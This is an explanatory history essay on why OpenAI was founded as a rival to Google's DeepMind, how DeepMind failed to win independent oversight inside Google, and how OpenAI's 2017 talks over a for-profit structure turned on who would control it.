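Musk gave the jury in his lawsuit a different origin for OpenAI: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word means someone who favours his own species, in this case over digital forms of life. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived.

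Musk and Page had been close friends, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. They clearly disagreed about AI, but accounts differ on when and where they fell out over it. Fortune (2023) takes its date from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), written for *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including two guests at the party it describes.

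| Account | Date of the quarrel | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Isaacson's biography, in Fortune | 2013 | A birthday party for Musk |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015 | Musk's 44th birthday party, in the Napa Valley |
| Musk's 2025 deposition, in Mother Jones | Late in Barack Obama's presidency | A stay at Page's house |
| Musk's 2026 testimony, in Roytburg | 2015 | A meeting with Page |

The most likely explanation is that Musk and Page had the argument several times. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that he used to talk to Page about AI safety late into the night, and he may have merged several conversations into one. Metz and colleagues write that at the Napa party, as Musk and the guests remembered it, Page described a future in which people merged with machines, many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, and the best won. Musk said that the machines would destroy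 humanity.

If Page first used the insult in July 2015, it can't be the reason OpenAI exists, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan, though it may have made him keener to fund OpenAI. A quarrel in 2013 fits better with what Musk did next. According to Isaacson, he urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google and told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Either way, Musk feared Google's control of AI well before Altman wrote to him.

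Musk also had a reason to tell the story this way in court, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its purpose and it helped his case if he had founded the lab as Google's opposite. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told" and notes that Musk told the court that nobody seeking to profit should control AI, but acknowledged that his own AI company was for-profit.

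### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's founders had agreed to sell to Google on the condition that an independent board oversee their AGI technology. The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, according to Metz and colleagues. Page also attended. The meeting did not lead to the independent oversight DeepMind wanted. In his biography of Hassabis, Mallaby says Musk used what he learned at the meeting to found OpenAI.

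Musk may well have learned something useful at the meeting about DeepMind's progress, or about how little power the board would have. But it took place nearly three months after Altman's first email and seven weeks after Musk had agreed to the plan for a rival lab. By then he had probably also been to the dinner with Sutskever and Brockman. The meeting may have strengthened his resolve or given him arguments to use with recruits, but it did not give him the idea. Mallaby relied heavily on Hassabis, and the order of events would have looked different to DeepMind, because Musk hosted its overseers in August and announced a competitor in December.

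Musk may have acted in bad faith, since he had already agreed to help build a competitor to DeepMind when he hosted a meeting about its safety.

### A board, a billion dollars and a name

On 20 November Altman sent Musk a plan for the lab's legal structure. The lab would be a nonprofit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board, and the three would elect two outsiders. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and he planned to refer to this rule in the researchers' contracts.

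This was an early attempt to make a safety promise legally binding, but it had gaps. The rule covered releasing a dangerous system but not building one. Three of the five directors would have been people who ran or funded the lab, so they could have approved a release even if both outsiders objected.

Musk replied that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator. He also thought the structure "doesn't seem optimal", because paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator shares would muddle their incentives. He suggested that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders). OpenAI published this email in 2024 as evidence that Musk had doubted the nonprofit form from the start.

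In court, Musk said of the founding, "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to," according to Quartz (2026). His email does not flatly contradict this, since he went on to fund a nonprofit. But the nonprofit was probably Altman's idea. Altman had suggested one in his first email, and Brockman credits him with it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Brockman was a defendant in the lawsuit, so the 2015 emails are better evidence than his memory. The trial did not settle whose account of the founding was right. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

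Two days after the exchange about the board, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. The founders had planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk proposed a $1 billion commitment instead, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wrote that he would cover whatever other donors did not.

Musk chose the figure by looking at the lab's rivals, and it had little to do with what the lab needed, since OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016. The announcement worked as a signal to recruits whether or not the money arrived, and Musk did not end up paying most of it. By February 2016 Altman was asking him for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of trial exhibits. Musk gave about $38 million in all, Mother Jones reports.

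Musk's dislike of DeepMind also showed in his suggestion for the lab's name. He proposed "Freemind" to signal opposition to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to Alan Turing. In December Musk drafted a sentence for the announcement saying that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated", but that phrase did not appear in the published statement.

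### The counterweight argument

The founders' reasoning, which can be called the counterweight argument, has four steps:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AGI.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain great power.
3. Google will probably be first, and it cannot be trusted with that power.
4. Therefore other people, with better aims, should build AGI too.

Altman's claim that nobody could stop AI is plausible if it means nobody could stop it permanently. Baum found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017, and no government could have closed them all. But the founders' case for a rival lab also depended on nobody being able to slow AGI down much, which is more doubtful. Only a few labs had large amounts of computing, and a delay of even five or ten years could have been valuable because so few people were working on safety. In August 2015 the two best-known AI safety institutes had budgets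 of about $1 million a year each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

Altman was preparing an open letter calling for AI regulation, which he could have used to test whether regulation could slow AI down. In his June plan, he proposed holding the letter back until the lab was under way, because he thought more people would then support it. This may have been good tactics, but it meant that he started building the lab before finding out whether regulation would work. Musk testified that he explained his fears to Obama in 2015, but a single conversation was also a weak test of whether regulation could work.

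Whether the first lab to build AGI would gain great power depends on how fast AI improves around that point. If an AGI could do the work of thousands of AI researchers, and so design a better version of itself within weeks, a lab with a lead of a few months might become impossible to catch. Researchers call such rapid improvement a *hard takeoff*. If improvement were slower, competitors would copy the first AGI within a year or so, and its builder would make a great deal of money but not gain control over others. In 2015 people on both sides of this question had only theoretical arguments. Musk feared a "unipolar world" in which one person controlled AI, and Brockman told a prospective recruit that the aim was to avoid creating a "quadrillion-dollar company or omnipotent surveillance state".

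If OpenAI's founders were right to fear that one person could use AGI to take power, their own lab was dangerous too. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new structure for the lab, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

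Google was the obvious favourite in 2015 because it had DeepMind, Google Brain and more computing power than anyone else. But Musk overstated its position when he said in 2023 that DeepMind had controlled "three-quarters of all AI talent" before OpenAI existed. In the 2018 count that alarmed him, all of Google accounted for less than a tenth of the papers submitted. Google's lead also did not mean it was close to building AI. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 per cent. Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing.

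Musk defended his estimate by saying that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Overestimating them may make a company work harder than it needs to, which does little harm at a car company but is a worse policy if hurrying is itself the danger. Many of the scientists on the original Manhattan Project joined because they feared a German bomb, though Germany turned out to be far from building one.

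Whether Google deserved trust is the hardest point to judge. Page ran Google and, if Musk reported his views fairly, did not much mind if machines replaced people, which would be a good reason not to want him in charge of AGI. DeepMind's founders were less consistent. In a talk reported by Business Insider's *Google*, Suleyman called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and compared AI to washing machines and tractors. Yet he and Hassabis had insisted on an ethics board and turned down a larger payout from Facebook, which refused their conditions, according to Metz and colleagues.

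There is less evidence to support Musk's fear of Hassabis himself. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports. But it was Hassabis who had warned Musk about AI. Over lunch at SpaceX, around 2012, Musk explained that people could escape the Earth's dangers by settling Mars, and Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind. A better reason for worry was that Google now owned the company, so Hassabis's intentions might not have much influence on what it did.

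Even if AGI was unstoppable and Google's lead was dangerous, Musk and Altman did not have to build a lab. They could have paid for more safety research outside the companies, as Musk was already doing. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced $7 million for 37 research teams, from a programme that he and the Open Philanthropy Project were funding. They could also have pressed Google to strengthen DeepMind's ethics board, or campaigned for regulation. The founders would have answered that outsiders have little influence over how a company builds AGI, and that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems. This is a serious reply, but they left it mostly unstated in the emails.

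The founders also had more than one idea of what their lab should achieve. In his May email, Altman wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first. In his June plan, the lab itself would be first and would then spread the technology widely. Musk later spoke of a "countervailing force". Such a force only has to stay close enough to Google to limit its power, and could in principle slow down whenever Google did, but a lab that aims to be first has to race Google from the start.

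### Would a second lab start a race?

The main objection to OpenAI was that it would help bring about the race its founders feared. Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that some of the people most eager to build AI also claim to fear it most. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's copy of their article, says in its subheading that distrust then "fueled a spiraling competition".

A lab with no close rival can pause for a year to test a system and lose only that year, but if a rival is close behind, the same pause might let the rival win. Distrust makes this worse, because a lab that believes its rival's victory would be a disaster can tell itself that skipping the tests is the responsible choice. The rival's leaders can reason the same way, and both labs end up taking less care than either would have taken alone.

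The founders could reply that the race had already begun, since large companies had bid against one another for Hinton and then for DeepMind. They could add that one more lab, with a few dozen employees, would hardly change how fast those companies moved. This was a good reply in 2015, but it became weaker as OpenAI grew. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

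Altman had also tried to design the lab so that its staff would have no financial reason to hurry. Under the June plan, researchers would own shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, whose value did not depend on what the researchers built. Unlike researchers at an ordinary AI company, they would not get richer if the lab released a successful product early. But people can also race for fame, or because they fear who else might win.

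Brockman hoped to avoid a contest. He wrote to Musk on 22 November that he wanted OpenAI "to enter the field as a neutral group", collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". A lab that other labs saw as neutral could have shared safety research and perhaps arranged agreements between competitors. OpenAI did later carry out joint safety research with DeepMind.

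But Brockman added in the same email that neutrality was probably the best way to turn OpenAI into "a leading research institution", so he saw it partly as a way to compete. Musk did not sound neutral when he told the new staff on launch day that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but had right on their side. Altman told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be planning "to go to war" over OpenAI's recruits, and that the recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. It is hard to be neutral when you believe that one side is in the wrong. DeepMind also had no reason to see OpenAI as neutral, since OpenAI was trying to hire many of the same people and Musk, its co-chair, had tried to block DeepMind's sale.

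### What each side needs to be true

A rough calculation helps to show what the disagreement turns on. Let *w* be the chance that the new lab reaches AGI before Google. Let *g* be the chance of disaster if Google controls AGI, and *n* the chance of disaster if the new lab does. Let *r* be the extra risk of disaster that comes from racing. Starting the lab makes the world safer only if

*w* × (*g* − *n*) > *r*.

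Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new lab has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and that the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if Google wins and 10 per cent if the new lab does. Founding the lab then reduces the risk by 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points. If racing adds more than 3 points, the founders have increased the overall risk, even though a win by their lab would be half as risky as a win by Google. If the two labs are equally trustworthy, founding the new one has no benefit, and any extra risk from racing increases the overall risk.

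This reasoning treats a disaster under either lab as equally bad, and it leaves out the benefit of a competitor that never wins. Google might behave better because a respected competitor existed, or the competitor might publish safety methods that Google then used. But the reasoning does show that, besides a low opinion of Google, the founders needed a real chance of catching up, a lab that would stay more trustworthy than Google once it was powerful, and a race that added little danger. Critics could agree that Google was unsafe and still object if they expected OpenAI to turn out much like Google, or thought that Google without close rivals would use its lead to be careful.

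Musk changed his mind about OpenAI's chances. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0 per cent and wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". If that estimate was right, OpenAI could not win, and any pressure it had put on DeepMind to hurry had probably done harm without any benefit. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, he said that OpenAI had turned a unipolar world into a bipolar one. He founded xAI the same year because he no longer trusted OpenAI either. Anyone who distrusts the leading lab can use the counterweight argument to justify starting another.

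The danger of leaving AGI to Google is harder to estimate, because it depended on whether DeepMind's founders could hold Google to the oversight they had asked for.

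## Why did DeepMind fail to win independent oversight inside Google?

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google before settling how outsiders would oversee it, and they never regained the bargaining power they gave up. Google owned the shares, the software and the staff contracts, and it had less reason to part with them each year as AI became more important to its products. The founders negotiated for years, found outside funding and told their staff that independence was coming, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

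### The conditions of the sale

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it accepted two conditions. It would set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, and it would not use that technology for military purposes or surveillance. Neither company announced the board. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) made it public, citing two people familiar with the deal.

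Google's promise of a neutral ethics board seems to have helped it buy DeepMind. Tallinn, who was not privy to the negotiations, says DeepMind turned down a higher offer partly because of that promise, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after the sale.

According to an anonymous source in the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Nobody has published the contract. Even if the source was right, that control would not have applied until DeepMind built an AGI and someone decided that it counted as one.

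The board met at SpaceX in August 2015, and there is no public record of a second meeting. Five months later, The Guardian asked Hassabis about the board at a press conference. He said it was "progressing very well", that its discussions were confidential, and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google for details several more times, but DeepMind would not say who sat on the board or what it discussed.

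Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, defended the silence. He told the newspaper that because the board dealt with long-term issues, doing the job well was probably more important than doing it quickly. That was reasonable in early 2017, when most researchers thought AGI was far away. But DeepMind's founders had apparently already decided that the board was not enough, since they were negotiating for something stronger.

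The condition on military use lasted longer. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google then published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The same year, DeepMind and its founders signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

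*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how these commitments failed. Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the events he recounts. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Turner considers this wording non-binding, and the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

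Google had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the condition he won in 2014, he said, "No, I don't think so." He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that AI companies needed to work with governments, and that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that weighing each case as it comes is not a principle, because a principle commits you in advance. Turner's argument is stronger,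 because the 2018 text listed things that Google would not do whatever the benefits, and the 2025 text has no such list. Hassabis may still be right that the world had changed enough to justify dropping the ban, but he was wrong to present that as keeping a commitment.

Outsiders can't tell whether Google broke the 2014 contract without seeing it. The parties may have agreed to change it, or it may have covered only technology that DeepMind built as a separate company. In practice, the condition no longer restricts Google.

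### The talks over independence

In August 2015, a few days before the ethics board met, Google announced a holding company, Alphabet, that would own Google and a number of smaller companies, each with its own chief executive. DeepMind's founders could now ask to become one of those separate companies, with a proper board. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of the talks that followed, known as Project Mario.

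The founders wanted a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either company would have needed two of the independents to outvote the other, so a great deal would have depended on who chose them. This was a much bigger demand than an ethics board, which can advise. A company's board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive and decide how to spend the money.

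In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive when Larry Page moved up to run Alphabet, objected that AI was central to Google's products. His objection was reasonable, because an independent DeepMind could have charged Google for its work or refused to do it. That summer DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent, and Google later used DeepMind's speech research in a voice assistant.

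The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google, according to Axios's report on Mallaby's book. Hoffman had been one of OpenAI's founding donors. Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years.

In June 2017 the founders told their staff that they planned to make DeepMind a "global interest company", their own term for an independent company that paid no dividends. British law has no such category, and the closest is probably a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and is used by many charities. Announcing the plan before Google had signed anything was risky. It put some pressure on Google, because refusing would now disappoint several hundred researchers, but it also meant the founders had promised their staff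 something they couldn't deliver without Google's agreement.

By 2018 the terms under discussion included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years, according to Mallaby. That is $1.5 billion a year, six times Karpathy's estimate of DeepMind's 2016 spending, excluding computing. Few funders other than Google could have paid so much. DeepMind would have gained its own board but still depended on Google for money, so the board would have had to be careful about what it refused.

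The deal never took effect, and DeepMind's side grew weaker in 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the company placed Suleyman on leave in August after controversy over some of the projects he led. A spokeswoman said only that he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years". He soon moved to a policy job at Google. *Book review* describes him as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but as lacking the political skills for the role he wanted. In December Page handed Alphabet to Pichai, who had objected to the plan and already ran Google.

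In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure for DeepMind was over. *The Wall Street Journal* reported this on 21 May, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces the main points. The founders had argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology, but an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications.

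The newspaper's report is the best check on Mallaby because it came out five years before his book and cited people familiar with the talks. It supports the main points of his account, which are that the talks went on for years, the founders wanted a legal form that nonprofits use, and Google ended the talks. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds from the same report that a partial spin-out was another option. The sums of money and the 3-3-3 board depend on Mallaby, and so largely on Hassabis, who has some reason to remember fighting hard.

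### Why the threat to leave was weak

The founders could not use Hoffman's money to take DeepMind out of Google, because only Google could sell the company. DeepMind, as a Google subsidiary, owned the patents and code and employed the researchers. A researcher could resign, but would have to leave behind the software, the computers and any unvested Google shares. English courts will also enforce a reasonable ban on joining a competitor for some months, which Californian courts generally will not.

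That left the threat of resigning and taking people along. It had some force, since Google had bought DeepMind largely for its staff. Turner made a similar calculation in 2026 while trying to stop the Pentagon deal. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might listen if about ten hard-to-replace people were ready to leave.

The threat to leave could only work if Google believed it, though, and leaving would have been very difficult for Hassabis. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, according to its accounts. A new lab of the same size would have used up Hoffman's $1 billion in under two years, and it would have had to replace the computers Google had been supplying. It would also have had to start without the code behind AlphaGo, and it might have faced a lawsuit.

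Hassabis also wanted to build AGI first. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of him is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Leaving Google could have meant spending several years rebuilding. If Hassabis believed that the first AGI would matter most, losing those years to OpenAI or Google Brain may have looked worse to him than staying without a proper board. Pichai could probably see this. If so, the rivalry among the labs made it harder for DeepMind to insist on oversight, even though that rivalry was supposed to make oversight more necessary.

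Delay helped Google because DeepMind needed more of Google's chips and money every year, and Google risked little by refusing independence as long as the researchers stayed. Hassabis considered leaving before the 2023 merger with Google Brain, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, which relays a report in The Information. He stayed and took charge of the merged lab.

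The founders had the most bargaining power in January 2014, when they still owned shares and Facebook was also bidding. After the sale, they could ask Google for independent oversight but had no way to compel it. During the negotiations, they could have asked for a special share that gave independent trustees a veto over certain uses of the technology, or for a clause that returned the patents if Google failed to set up the board. No account of the sale mentions either. Google might have refused and bought something else, and DeepMind might then have run short of money.

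### Two panels of outsiders

DeepMind and Google did set up two panels of outsiders whose members the public could name. Both ended by the company's decision.

DeepMind created its first independent oversight body for its health division, which Suleyman ran. The division was building Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys may be failing, with the Royal Free hospital trust in London. The trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in July 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law by sharing them.

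The independent reviewers of DeepMind Health first met in June 2016. They planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist who had advised the health service. According to The Guardian, Suleyman said they would have no contracts or pay and would be "free to speak publicly". In their second report, published in June 2018, the reviewers asked DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its links to Alphabet.

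Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would probably not continue. It said the panel had suited a British health unit but was unlikely to suit a global effort. Critics, including the legal researcher Julia Powles, said the move broke DeepMind's promise never to connect patients' data to Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. Both sides may have been right about the data. Either way, the reviewers could criticise DeepMind Health in public but had no say in moving Streams, the main thing they were reviewing, to Google.

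Google's own panel lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019 the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members would meet four times that year to discuss how Google applied its AI principles. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

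The employees argued that an ethics council should not include someone who opposed equal rights for people whom AI might harm. James wrote in *The Washington Post* that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility. Google had presumably chosen her so that American conservatives would also trust the council. Other critics thought the council's lack of power mattered more than its membership, since eight people meeting four times a year could not have stopped a project.

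DeepMind also opened a research unit on ethics and society in October 2017, as *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. Its job was to study how new technology affects society, so it did not provide oversight.

### Influence in place of structure

According to Mallaby, Hassabis now thinks he can protect safety better through his influence inside Google than through formal structures. He may be rationalizing, since he asked for a formal structure and Google refused, but there are good arguments for his view.

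A 3-3-3 board would have overseen only DeepMind, while Google Brain went on building AI under Pichai with more computers and no independent directors. By staying, Hassabis ended up in charge of both labs and had a say over nearly all of Google's most advanced AI. Outsiders also know less than insiders, and the ethics board was still learning about the subject two years after the sale. Google could also afford to fund research that earned nothing for years, and Axios credits its cash with giving DeepMind's scientists the freedom to make major discoveries.

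In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Turner accepts this as evidence that Google's review can stop at least some projects. But Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", so the public would not have known about the review if somebody had not shown Bloomberg the records. Two months later Google signed the broader deal with the Pentagon.

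Outsiders cannot check influence of this kind, as Turner's own campaign shows. In his spare time he wrote a 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts. It required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to pick out people from bulk data unless they were already under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. Management could overrule the panel, but this would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees. On 1 April 2026 Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. They did not reply to his first message, later passed him to their staff, and had given him no assessment when Google signed.

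Turner admits that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations, and he had reason to be angry. Even if he is right about the sequence of events, nobody outside the company can be sure whether Hassabis argued against the deal and lost, stayed out of it, or supported it. His public remarks about a more dangerous world suggest that he supported it. If DeepMind had had a board with independent directors, the deal would probably have come to a vote, and a director who lost could have resigned and explained why.

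Hassabis's experience is also weaker evidence against formal structures than it seems. The bodies that failed were advisory, and Google could ignore or close them. The 3-3-3 board would have had legal powers, but Google never let DeepMind try it, so it is unknown whether such a board would have restrained Google more.

DeepMind's influence inside Google also rested with one person, Hassabis. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as senior vice-president and reports directly to Pichai. He promised that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change and that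 the lab would work with "absolute intention and velocity".

After the change, DeepMind no longer had its own chief executive. Three of its engineers told Nolan that the change also moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and cost the lab some of its independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. The engineers spoke anonymously at a time of low morale, when the lab had missed several deadlines for a new model. A Google spokesperson disputed their account, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis would stay in London with an expanded role.

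Hassabis may keep much of his influence as chairman, but he can't pass it on to a successor, whereas a board seat would have kept its votes no matter who held it. Google listened to Hassabis partly because he had founded the lab, won a Nobel Prize and would have been very hard to replace. Kavukcuoglu may care just as much about safety, but he starts without most of those advantages.

Some of DeepMind's staff have meanwhile sought formal power of their own. In May 2026 a group in London began campaigning for union recognition, after the Pentagon deal and more than a year of anger over the removal of the bans. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. A recognised union could bargain over pay and conditions. It would have no right to block a contract, though it could make one harder to sign.

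In 2026 Hassabis called for a US government body to set standards for the most advanced AI labs, similar to FINRA, which supervises the country's stockbrokers. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a critical commentary on that proposal, calls the sale of DeepMind "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold it on condition that something like the Pentagon deal would not happen. A government regulator would at least not depend on Google for its existence, unlike every body that has overseen DeepMind so far.

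## Why did OpenAI take on investors, and did its nonprofit keep control?

OpenAI took on investors because its leaders decided in 2017 that donations would never pay for as much computing as Google had. The nonprofit has kept the legal power to choose the company's directors ever since. But when its board dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from staff and investors forced it to take him back within days. In 2025 the nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above a fixed limit.

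### What AGI would cost

In the July 2017 email asking for 5,000 GPUs, Sutskever wrote that he expected OpenAI's hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and that he had "reason to believe" less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI. OpenAI spent $28.7 million in total that year, so $10 billion was about 350 times its annual spending.

He also thought there was little time. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if someone had found the right algorithm. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, but it was not. OpenAI's leaders were right that progress would depend on computing, but they were hurrying partly because of forecasts that predicted progress too soon.

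In a 2024 account written as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. But its leaders were discussing smaller sums that summer. In late August, Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that they wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the start, because the data centre alone would cost that much. Zilis thought a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

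Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also said that Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation Open Philanthropy was already a donor, disliked the idea of a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed to anything. By January 2018, Brockman had found people who were willing to donate and who also had a "very large appetite" for investing. Donations could probably have sustained OpenAI at its existing size for some years, but they would not have come near $10 billion.

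### Who would be in charge

Musk agreed that the structure might have to change. After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. A week later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage path. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date.

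The negotiations over the for-profit company took about six weeks, and most of the argument was about control. Brockman and Sutskever asked, through Zilis, for an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They would accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Musk called this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. He wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares and, by OpenAI's account, to be chief executive. OpenAI also claims he said on a call that he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

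On 13 September Musk proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors and the holders of ordinary shares would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. At 16, he expected to have a quarter of the influence.

Musk may well have meant to give up control, but the rules he proposed would have let him keep it. Each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have blocked every new appointment and kept their four-to-three majority.

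Two days later, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a declared public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

Sutskever and Brockman stopped the deal on 20 September with an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They warned Musk that he could become a dictator. They also pointed out that he had said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

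They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that they had not pressed Musk harder over control because they expected their shares to make them money within two or three years. OpenAI published the email to embarrass Musk, but these passages also embarrass OpenAI's side, which makes the email more convincing than a statement written for court.

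Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### Tesla, and Musk's departure

OpenAI still needed money. That winter its leaders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

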